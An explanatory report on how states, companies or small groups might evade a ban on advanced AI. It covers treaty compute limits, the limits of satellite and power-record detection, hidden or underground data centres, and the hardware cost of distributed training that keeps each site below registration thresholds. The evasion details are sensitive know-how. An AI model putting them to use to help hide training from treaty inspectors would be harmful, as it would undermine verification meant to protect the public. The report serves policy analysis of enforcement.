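# Evading a ban on advanced AI, and how carefully secret developers work

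## What a ban on advanced AI would forbid, and what counts as evading it

A ban on advanced AI is a law or international agreement that forbids building AI systems above a certain level of capability, or above a certain size used as a proxy for capability. Most proposals aim to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They would also forbid many of the steps that lead toward it, because nobody can say in advance which step is the last safe one. Some of the proposed bans are permanent, while others are moratoriums, which last for a set period or until some condition is met.

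Critics raise two objections to nearly every such proposal. The first is that somebody would carry on in secret. The second is that the ban would then leave the most dangerous work to people less careful than the developers it stopped.

### What developers need

Developers train a modern AI model by having computers process a very large body of data and adjust the model's internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) until its outputs improve. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley research group that argues for a halt, names compute, data and algorithms as the main drivers of progress. Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model, and algorithms are the methods that turn compute and data into a capable model. Skilled people are a fourth input as long as humans do most of the research.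 Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of them matter to the most advanced work.

Most proposals state their limits in units of compute, because regulators can count compute more easily than ideas. Compute is easier to count because it runs on specialised chips that few firms can make. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all of the advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that goes with them, and ASML alone builds the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines needed to produce advanced chips.

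A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total number of them measures the size of a training run. An H100-equivalent is a unit of speed: the computing power of one H100, an Nvidia chip for data centres, which at 16-bit precision performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Multiplication connects the two units:

total FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved in practice × seconds

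Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed in 8-bit precision, where the chip is twice as fast as at 16-bit, would together carry out about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. At that rate, they would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) use this calculation in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* to make the limits in their draft treaty consistent with one another.

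A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a rule requires reporting or permission, or forbids the activity outright. It stands in for a direct limit on capability, which Scher and colleagues would prefer, because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. A fixed threshold also permits more capable models as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years under a ban, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that needed about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start.

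### What the proposals would forbid

Under the fifteen-article draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states, each of which would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP on its territory. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the facility. The upper limit is about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and was near the state of the art in August 2025. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit to leave a buffer against better algorithms.

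Existing models get a tighter limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers had released the weights of many of them for anyone to download. Nobody could stop people from using those models, but Scher and colleagues think a treaty could prevent large modifications to them.

The draft would also give owners 120 days to place every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in a facility that their government had declared to the coalition. An undeclared site is a facility that a state should have declared but did not. Inspectors would monitor what the declared chips were doing, and the coalition would track new chips from the factory onward.

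Limits on hardware alone would fail if algorithms kept improving, so the draft also restricts research that makes AI more capable or makes the agreement harder to verify. This includes work on training methods that need much less compute, better AI chips, and distributed training, in which developers train one model on networked computers at several sites. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

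To catch cheats, the coalition would rely on national intelligence services, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which any party can request at short notice for a suspected site in another state. The host state would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. But a council whose founding members are the United States and China must approve each challenge inspection by consensus, so either country could apparently block one on its own soil. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version of the text from If Anyone Builds It, gives the decision to a majority of a council of fifteen. Scher and colleagues rely more on the two powers spying on each other. Against a proven violator, their draft allows sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on data centres.

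Three other proposals from 2025 set higher limits: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. The table is based on the comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten. The conversions into H100-equivalents are approximate and assume 16-bit precision.

| Proposal | Training banned above | Approval, monitoring or licence from | Limits on chip clusters |
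| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | declared and monitored above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | no figure | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | licence from about 100 H100-equivalents, ban above about 10,000 |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | licence from about 1,000 H100-equivalents, ban above about 100,000 |

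The strictest and loosest bans set compute limits that differ by a factor of a thousand. Under the assumptions of the sixteen-chip example, a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents (roughly the size below which outside detection gets much harder) would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over a day, 10²⁵ in twelve days, and 10²⁷ in more than three years. A low limit gives more margin for error about which models are dangerous, but far more people would be able to break it.

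### What is law now

As of December 2026, no binding halt on advanced AI appears to be in force anywhere. The most concrete attempt in the United States is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, from just after the November midterm elections, says that both the Senate and House versions had gone to committee and had not become law. The House version would pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system. A separate ban on superintelligence would be permanent, and individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to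 20 years.

By contrast, current federal policy, set by Executive Order 14409, rules out mandatory licensing before developers release new models. Britain also has a bill to ban superintelligent AI (Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). Andrea Miotti, lead author of *A Narrow Path*, was still calling for a prohibition in September (Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*).

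The American bill's definition of superintelligence is already disputed. It covers any AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, and the bill would also restrict systems that could help create such AI. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. If that is right, it would be hard to tell an evader from an ordinary company. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by presuming that anyone who exceeds the treaty's limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors can then focus on the number of computing operations rather than the developer's intentions, though some harmless projects would break the rule unless the coalition exempted them.

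### Evasion, and three things close to it

Evasion means continuing an activity forbidden by a law or agreement that binds the actor, either by hiding the activity or by exploiting a gap in the rule. If the United States and China had both joined the draft treaty, a Chinese military laboratory that trained a 10²⁵ FLOP model at an undeclared site would be evading it, and so would an American start-up that did the same in a rented warehouse. Each would be running a covert project, which is an AI development effort kept secret from those who enforce the ban. A developer is visible if regulators and the public know that it exists and what it mainly does, even if nobody regulates it closely.

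A state that never joined the treaty does not violate it by continuing to develop advanced AI. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, the main agreement against their spread. Such a state may have no reason to hide its work, in which case better detection would not stop it. The draft treaty would deny it AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and the threat of sanctions and force would apply to it as much as to members.

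Open withdrawal is distinct from evasion, though one country can do both. North Korea evaded the Non-Proliferation Treaty by producing undeclared plutonium, which led the International Atomic Energy Agency (the UN's nuclear inspectorate) to require a special inspection. It later left the treaty and, in 2006, tested a bomb. United Nations sanctions did not end its programme. Scher and colleagues would require a state leaving a ban on advanced AI to give twelve months' notice and, within that time, to give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. They concede that barriers to withdrawal are hard to make work in practice.

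Exploiting a gap in the rules also counts as evasion, even if no court would punish it, because it continues what the drafters meant to stop. The obvious way to do this under the draft treaty is to split a large stock of chips into many sets of fifteen. However, the treaty counts separate machines as one cluster if they work on a task together, or if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total. Scher and colleagues also limit the combined memory of the chips to block distributed training, whereas the definition in the If Anyone Builds It version covers only their computing speed. Other gaps look harder to close. Better prompting can make an old model more capable, but it does not count as training because it does not change the model's parameters. A ban on machine learning alone might also push researchers toward some new kind of AI outside the definition. Scher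 and colleagues therefore define AI so broadly that they admit the definition may include spellcheckers.

### Who would try

Scher considers three kinds of evader. The most formidable is a state running a secret project like the Manhattan Project. The state would be very good at security and might own hidden data centres, and the enforcers might not know the project existed.

Established AI companies, which in Scher's examples include OpenAI and DeepSeek, are highly skilled at building AI. They generally obey the law, and the authorities know where to find them. It is hard to ensure that their permitted business, such as serving existing models to customers, does not conceal forbidden research. Auditors and automated review of a company's code could help with that, but not with finding a project that is still hidden.

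The remaining evaders are academics and small groups with little money, some of them acting out of conviction. Scher expects them to progress slowly or by discovering a new kind of method, if they progress at all. They may also be discovered, because people who believe in their work sometimes publish it.

Scher guesses that criminal penalties and stigma would shrink total frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. The estimate also depends on research still needing people. If AI systems do most AI research, which he thinks likely within several years, a covert project would need chips far more than recruits, and fewer people could reveal it.

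### How to read the historical cases

No government has yet enforced a ban on advanced AI, so the evidence about evasion has to come from other prohibitions: those on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, on alcohol and drugs, and on the editing of human embryos. Today's controls on the export of AI chips are a closer parallel, but a recent one. Four questions make these cases comparable:

1. What did the evader hide, and who was the evader?
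2. How and when did others find out?
3. What did secrecy cost the evader in time, money or quality?
4. How did the safety of the hidden work compare with that of a lawful counterpart?

To judge whether secrecy makes developers less careful, we have to compare secret laboratories with open ones from the same period. If both had accidents at a similar rate, an accident at a secret laboratory is weak evidence that secrecy was the cause.

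All four answers suffer from a selection effect, because the known cases of evasion are mostly those that somebody discovered. For example, Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment is in the historical record partly because other governments passed satellite images and documents to the International Atomic Energy Agency. A similar programme that left no such traces would not appear on any list of cases, so using the list to estimate how long evaders stay hidden would give too short an answer. The bias probably affects the evidence on safety as well. Accidents attract attention, so careless projects are more likely to be discovered than careful ones, and the known evaders may be more reckless than evaders in general.

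## Hiding the computers

A covert AI project would need chips, and large numbers of chips draw a lot of power and give off a lot of heat. Enforcers can look for these physical signs, but they are much harder to find at smaller sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten, researchers at the Existential Risk Observatory, start from the rule that inspectors must control any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement. Inspectors therefore have three tasks: preventing misuse of monitored chips, keeping newly made chips inside the monitoring system, and finding undeclared chips. The analysis covers specialised AI chips but not gaming cards or ordinary processors. It assesses only technical feasibility, so a task that looks solvable could still fail for legal or political reasons.

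### Why the search for hidden chips fails first

Inspectors can visit a declared facility, film it, measure its power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check the results. If they still cannot tell what the chips are doing, they can cut the power to the whole building. With a lower compute threshold, more people can break the rule, which makes inspection more expensive but not impossible.

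New chips are also manageable because few factories make them. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared facility, and if that failed, governments could halt production. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for advanced AI chips today. If developers could break an agreement using cruder chips, a secret factory might be possible, but it would still be larger and easier to spot than the data centre that used its chips.

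The search for undeclared chips has no such fallback, since nobody can switch off a facility they have not found. It also gets harder as the threshold falls, because smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings and there are more buildings of that size to check. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that this task fails first. If it fails, inspectors monitor only the computers that owners have declared. Even so, the eight proposals they reviewed pay more attention to watching declared chips than to finding hidden ones.

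If good chip tracking kept new chips from being diverted once a ban began, the hidden stock could not grow, and enforcers would only have to find chips that already existed on the first day. The weak point would then be the period before the ban, when a government that saw it coming could still put chips aside legally.

### What outsiders can see

One H100 draws 700 watts, which Scher and colleagues compare to the consumption of an average American home. A site with tens of thousands of them needs heavy power lines, which are visible even in satellite images that anyone can buy or download. Scher and colleagues expect an inspection to be straightforward to arrange once somebody notices a building with unexplained power use.

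Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the research group identifies large AI data centres by their outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators, and nearby electrical substation. The group rarely starts from images alone. For example, it learned from the New York Times that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, then searched images of the right county for buildings that resembled an Amazon site in Indiana.

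Cooling equipment is the most revealing of these features, especially at larger sites. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts (MW) and could fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. Its cooling plant would look far too large for the building. At a site a tenth of that size, the cooling equipment resembles what hospitals and hotels have on their roofs. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre shipping container, and its cooling looks like ordinary air conditioning.

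Power records likewise become less useful as sites get smaller. A 2023 estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, who think it is probably too low, put the number of data centres above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide. An inspectorate could plausibly visit all of them. Above 0.1 MW the estimate rises to between 10,000 and 30,000, and millions of American businesses use electricity on that scale. Even at 10 MW, a steady load does not prove that a site runs AI, because smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also draw power steadily. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some of which draw up to 500 MW.

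Koopmanschap and Barten therefore put the limit at about 10 MW. Satellites can find most undisguised sites above that size, but detection drops sharply below it.

The figure rests on one small open study. In 2025 Joshua Clymer built a program to tell data centres from other buildings. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed the four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Because the sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, the method's limit could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the study does not establish the smallest detectable site, and that intelligence agencies may do better than open researchers. They do not give a rate of false alarms, which matters a great deal when searching a whole country, because a program that wrongly flagged one building in a thousand would produce a thousand false leads for every million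 buildings.

Other evidence suggests that 10 MW may be too optimistic. Epoch AI warns that it can miss data centres below 100 MW, and that some large ones, such as those built to Amazon's standard design, have no obvious cooling equipment outside. One such Amazon site can hold tens of thousands of AI chips, though Epoch expects the design to become less practical as chips run hotter. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch estimated that its catalogue covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Most of the sites it lists are in the United States. The rest of the capacity is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch gives priority to the largest sites and leaves out most of those that opened before 2024. But the catalogue was this incomplete even though the operators were not trying to hide their sites.

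The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* similarly concludes that satellite images work well for following construction but poorly for finding data centres from scratch, partly because outside researchers have trouble getting recent images. Governments with their own satellites would not have that problem.

Pictures are much more useful for checking what the owner of a known site has declared. In April 2025, the developer of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structure was complete, but satellite images from that month showed unfinished foundations. At the Colossus data centre in Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from a chartered aircraft showed 35. The company began to remove the extra turbines after public complaints. Because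 both cases involved declared sites, they provide little evidence about how long an undeclared one would stay hidden.

### Disguised sites

All these estimates assume that nobody has tried to conceal the building. If someone does, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think a site at the upper end would be difficult to hide. They call this part of their analysis under-investigated and very uncertain.

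Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) conclude in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that a state could put 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed, but only at great cost, with severe maintenance problems and a good chance that others would notice the construction. They think it would be much easier to hide the computers underground or in ordinary-looking industrial buildings.

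Foreign governments may see an underground site being dug without learning its purpose, because some detection methods may not distinguish a data centre from other underground construction (Scher and Thiergart, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2025). Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s would need about 130 MW. The reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate that much, so even a site of this size might not show up on the public grid. They would also use spies, whistleblowers and interviews to increase confidence that no such site exists.

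*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) also proposes using the records of companies that supply data centres, because a data centre needs many specialised parts besides chips. Inspectors could also check the design of data centres, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear facilities, to make sure that a declared building has no hidden rooms for undeclared chips.

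Which of these methods enforcers could use depends on who the evader is. A government that suspects a company on its own territory can ask the utility for power records, fly over the building, and send in the police. If the government runs the project, it can close its airspace and withhold the records. Foreign powers would then have to rely on satellites, their own spies, and whatever inspections the treaty allowed. Enforcers might therefore catch a start-up in a rented warehouse even if it used less than the 10 MW limit, but miss a military laboratory that used more.

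### How much computing fits in a hidden site

Suppose that a site has 10,000 H100-equivalents, that each performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, and that the operators achieve 40 per cent of this speed in practice. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is about twice the 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5, a model that OpenAI released in 2025. It is also well above the proposed limits of 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, but short of 10²⁷. (The earlier estimate for a cluster of this size assumed faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50 per cent of peak speed.)

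The table repeats the calculation for other sizes and sets the results beside the detection estimates of Koopmanschap and Barten.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | FLOP in one year | Training limits passed within the year | Finding an undisguised site from outside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | infeasible |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁴, 10²⁵ | much harder |
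| 10,000 | 10 MW | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁴, 10²⁵ | mostly possible |
| 100,000 | 100 MW or more | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 10²⁴, 10²⁵, 10²⁷ | possible |

The strictest limit, 10²⁴, is the hardest to enforce by looking at buildings, because a site the size of a shipping container could break it in under ten months. Limits on chip clusters have the same problem. In all three proposals that include them, they start at about 1,000 H100-equivalents or fewer, well below the size at which satellites are useful, so enforcers would have to find most violations in some other way.

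At the other end of the range, a disguised site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could exceed even the loosest proposed limit in under a year. The resulting model's capability would also depend on the project's data and methods.

These figures also get worse over time. If algorithms kept improving threefold each year, the earlier rate, a training run that needs 10,000 H100-equivalents today would need only about 40 after five years. If restrictions on research held the improvement to 50 per cent a year, the same run would still need about 1,300, so dangerous projects would stay large enough to find for longer.

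### Counting chips instead of buildings

Enforcers could also use sales data to work out how many AI chips exist and who owns them, and so how many are missing. Koopmanschap and Barten use data in which Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belonged to Chinese customers that Epoch did not name individually, and about 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners.

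Most of those 3.4 million chips are probably not hidden. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the category includes smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, businesses that run their own models, and national laboratories. CoreWeave, one of the cloud companies, has 850 MW of active data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that further work would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

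An upper bound of a million missing chips is not very reassuring, because a site with 10,000 chips can exceed the compute used for GPT-5 in a year. That is one per cent of the missing chips, or about one in every 2,000 chips in the world.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* bases its estimate on sellers' accounts, analysts' estimates and news reports. It records who owns the chips, but it does not follow individual chips or record where they are. A company could move part of its stock to an undeclared building without changing the estimate. If the figure of 15.7 million were one per cent too high, another 157,000 chips would be missing. These figures exclude chips smuggled into China, which Epoch estimates separately.

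An enforcement agency could do far better than researchers who depend on public sources, because it could demand sales records, visit buyers, and count the chips in each building. Five companies (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) control about two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, by Epoch AI's estimate, so they would be an easy place to start. The last few per cent, spread among thousands of smaller owners, would be difficult to find.

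### What it costs to split the work up

An evader might not need a large site, because distributed training splits one run among several smaller ones. This used to require extremely fast connections between sites, but newer methods need far less communication.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses a simulator to estimate what this kind of evasion would cost if every site stayed too small to need registration under any existing proposal. Robi Rahman, who built the simulator, found that given up to two years, $1.6 million of hardware would be enough to pass 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the draft treaty written by his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Passing 10²⁵ FLOP would take $31 million of hardware, and passing 10²⁶ would take $3.8 billion. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP and California's SB 53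 sets one at 10²⁶, though both laws impose duties on developers above the threshold and do not forbid the training.

The first tenfold increase in compute multiplies the cost by about 19, and the next by more than 120. Splitting up the work is wasteful, and the waste grows with the number of sites. Rahman estimates that at 10²⁵ FLOP the evader pays about three times as much as someone with a single large cluster. The $3.8 billion run would also produce a worse model for the money, only about as good as one trained efficiently in one place with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is roughly the amount Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, a model from 2023. These prices cover only hardware, so staff, premises and electricity would be extra.

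The further each of the three figures goes beyond what anybody has tried, the less we should trust it. The largest published training run of this kind used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The $1.6 million estimate is for a run about twice as large as that one, which worked, and the $3.8 billion estimate is for a run about 200 times as large. Most of the experiments behind the simulator were smaller still, and Rahman extrapolated from them by a factor of up to 300 in model size and up to 250 in the number of copies of the model training at once. He considers it well supported that evaders could cross the thresholds, but he says the exact values become very uncertain above 10²⁶ FLOP.

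Some of his assumptions favour the evader. He assumes the project has unlimited good training data, although the largest runs would need more text than developers have so far been able to collect from the open web. He also assumes it can run for two years, even though the chance of discovery keeps growing during that time. He finds that a six-month run would still exceed the thresholds by a wide margin. Other assumptions work against the evader. He usually assumes that performance gets worse when he extends results to larger scales, and the record-sized run did better than several of his original settings had predicted.

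### Remedies

Rahman recommends four countermeasures and rates how well each would work.

| Remedy | Against private evaders | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip registry with location checks | high | medium | low |
| Whistleblower programmes | high | low | very low |
| Limit on the memory of unregistered clusters | medium | medium | low |
| Challenge inspections | medium | medium | low |

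He rejects capping internet speeds because it would burden the whole population, and monitoring internet traffic because he expects it to catch almost nobody.

A chip registry would record who holds each chip and every transfer. It works especially well against distributed training, which wastes computing power and so requires more chips. Location checks would strengthen the registry. A server in a known place sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between the two. If many chips stopped answering at once, the authorities would know something was wrong.

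Today's chips cannot do this, and manufacturers can add the capability later only to chips that already have suitable firmware. Rahman expects this gap to last as long as the existing chips remain useful. A registry would therefore work best for future chips, but the search for hidden capacity mainly concerns existing ones.

MIRI added a memory limit to the draft treaty in April. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) sets it at 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. An evader would then need about five times as many sites. MIRI wrote that this would nearly double the cost, while Rahman estimated a month later that it would add roughly 50 per cent for a model at 10²⁵ FLOP. The limit would not affect the $1.6 million case, because that hardware already complies.

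More sites also mean more people who could talk, because each site needs people to buy, install and repair its equipment. Rahman would offer these people money and legal protection, as American financial regulators do for informants, who receive 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. This would work at once, without any changes to chips. It is weaker against a state, because a programme run by one country has trouble reaching insiders in another.

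MIRI argues that these measures together make it highly unlikely that anyone could keep a distributed project secret. That seems plausible for a project that costs billions of dollars and has technicians at thousands of sites, but much less so for the smallest projects in the range. Hardware worth $1.6 million is a modest purchase for a company, and only a handful of people would need to know what it was for. At that scale, the draft treaty's effectiveness would depend heavily on how many existing chips the authorities had registered before the evader bought any.

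## How far a hidden AI project could get

A covert project with hidden chips would still have to build something more capable than the models that existed when the ban began. It could use more compute for training, find better algorithms, or do both. Enforcers may find algorithm research harder to police, since it can require far fewer chips than a large training run.

### Research on a few chips

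*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) measures how much computing power researchers used to invent the methods behind two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Peter Barnett, who works at MIRI, listed 36 innovations in pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of text. For each one, he added up the operations in the original paper's experiments and worked out the speed of the hardware.

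About half of the innovations needed fewer than 8 H100s. About half also needed less total compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, an early language model (roughly 10²¹ FLOP). Nine used a negligible amount. Most of those nine do the same arithmetic more efficiently, so researchers could check them without training a model. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, came from experiments on a single machine less than a tenth as fast as one H100.

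Later accounts of these results sometimes give a different figure, saying that about two-thirds of the innovations used under 16 H100s. Both figures fit Barnett's data. He could estimate the hardware for only 23 of the innovations, of which 13 used fewer than 8 H100s and 15 used no more than 16. The true shares are probably lower, because 10 of the other 13 innovations used more than 10²² FLOP.

Even so, all 36 stayed below 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft treaty's limit for a single training run. The largest used 3.85 × 10²³ FLOP, which a hidden site with 100 H100-equivalents, small enough for a shipping container, could perform in under four months. But the site could not have reproduced every innovation, because some of them make large numbers of chips work together, and the largest test of those ran on the equivalent of about 480 H100s.

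New ideas are also taking more compute to develop. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, total compute grew about 2.5-fold each year. Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 used more than 6 × 10²² FLOP. If the trends continued to 2028, the median innovation would take about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP. The finding that half of innovations need very little hardware therefore depends heavily on older work, and an evader who started now might find that others had already published the ideas that need little compute.

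Barnett counts only the experiments that researchers published, so his totals leave out failed ones. A hidden team would need chips for its failures too. But none of the leading laboratories he studied was very short of chips, and a team that was would probably run smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) cites DeepSeek-V3 as a sign of how much computing better methods can save. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours to train the model, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on better chips to train a version of Llama that performed about as well or worse. DeepSeek's total equals 320 chips running for a year, though some people doubt the figure it reported.

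Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

### Ideas that pay off only at large scale

A discovery made with few resources may be of little use to someone who cannot apply it to a large model. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by trying to account for Ho and colleagues' (2024) estimate that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

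Researchers started with a small transformer and removed modern improvements one at a time, measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same score. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of ten. Adding other papers' estimates for methods the researchers had not tested brought the total to less than a factor of 100 at small scale, which left most of the 22,000-fold reduction unexplained.

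Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers of several sizes alongside LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute. Suppose that a model's avoidable error falls in proportion to C^(−α) under the old design and C^(−β) under the new one, where C is the training compute. The factor by which the new design cuts the compute bill is then:

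f(C) = k × C^(1 − α/β)

Here k is a constant. The saving is the same at every scale if the two exponents are equal, and grows with C if β is larger. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM at a low level of performance and 29 times less at a higher one. The extrapolated saving at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP was 352-fold. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data cut compute by another factor of 3.7 at that scale. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes together made up 88 per cent of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

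These results are compatible with Barnett's. Inventing the transformer took very little compute, but most of its benefit appeared later, in much larger models. A hidden team might find a comparable idea on eight chips but miss its value because the improvement would look modest in a small test. The opposite mistake is also common. According to Scher, people in the industry report that many ideas work well in small experiments but scale poorly.

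However, "large scale" in this research is small for a covert project. The site with 100 H100-equivalents would pass 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in about four days, so it could use all the gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured. Its scale would limit it only with future methods that need much more compute to show their benefits.

The evidence is also indirect, because the transformers in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters and the headline figures come from extending the curves far beyond that size. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another explanation: developers may have found methods that suit large scale because they were buying more compute every year. Researchers who expected to have only a few thousand chips would have reason to look for different methods.

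### How long a compute threshold holds

How quickly a compute threshold weakens depends on how fast algorithms improve. Let D be the compute that a dangerous model would need today, T the threshold, and g the factor by which efficiency improves each year. A dangerous run fits under the threshold after t years, where:

t = log(D ÷ T) ÷ log(g)

Nobody knows D. The table assumes 10²⁷ FLOP for illustration and takes the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ as T.

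| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis for the rate | Years until the run fits under 10²⁴ FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3× | historical trend cited by Scher and colleagues | 6 |
| 2.1× | reconstruction of 2012–2023 by Gundlach and colleagues | 9 |
| 1.44× | a third of the historical pace | 19 |
| 1.12× | a tenth of the historical pace | 63 |

The last two rows rest on informal guesses. MIRI suggested in November 2025 that if the 500 most important researchers stopped work, algorithmic progress would fall to perhaps a third of its current rate. The figure of a tenth is the upper end of Scher's guess about how much research effort would survive criminal penalties. Using it here assumes that progress falls in proportion to effort. On these numbers, a ban that stopped research effectively could keep the same threshold for decades, while one that only limited hardware would have to lower it every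 few years.

Averages also hide sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone equalled about two years of ordinary progress, and they worry that enforcers would have little warning of another invention like it. The average also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of modern models improves by 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs and by nothing when compared with ordinary transformers. A threefold yearly gain in the past therefore does not establish that a covert project starting from today's methods would get the same.

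Much of a small developer's progress comes from other people's discoveries. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that small developers could catch up more slowly if leading companies kept their methods secret. A ban that ended open publication could similarly slow a covert project, which would have to make its own discoveries or steal them.

### Two estimates of a covert project

MIRI guessed in November 2025 that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring under its treaty. Some owners might hide chips before the agreement began, and others might convert gaming cards. MIRI did not use a model to produce this range, and it says that nobody knows the real number. It thinks the total would probably be too low to be a major concern, but says this is hard to predict.

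The range is less reassuring when converted to FLOP. Under the earlier assumptions about hidden sites, 10,000 H100-equivalents would pass the treaty's limit in three days. If one project controlled all 500,000, it could perform 6.3 × 10²⁷ operations in a year, about 95 times the estimate for GPT-5. A project that size would use around 500 megawatts and would probably have to spread its chips over several sites, which would waste some of their computing power. Still, the compute threshold would not stop a project anywhere in MIRI's range. Its main obstacle would be working out how to turn that much compute into superintelligence.

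The upper end may also be too low. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. China could declare those chips under a treaty, but if it chose not to, the sellers' records would be of little help in locating them.

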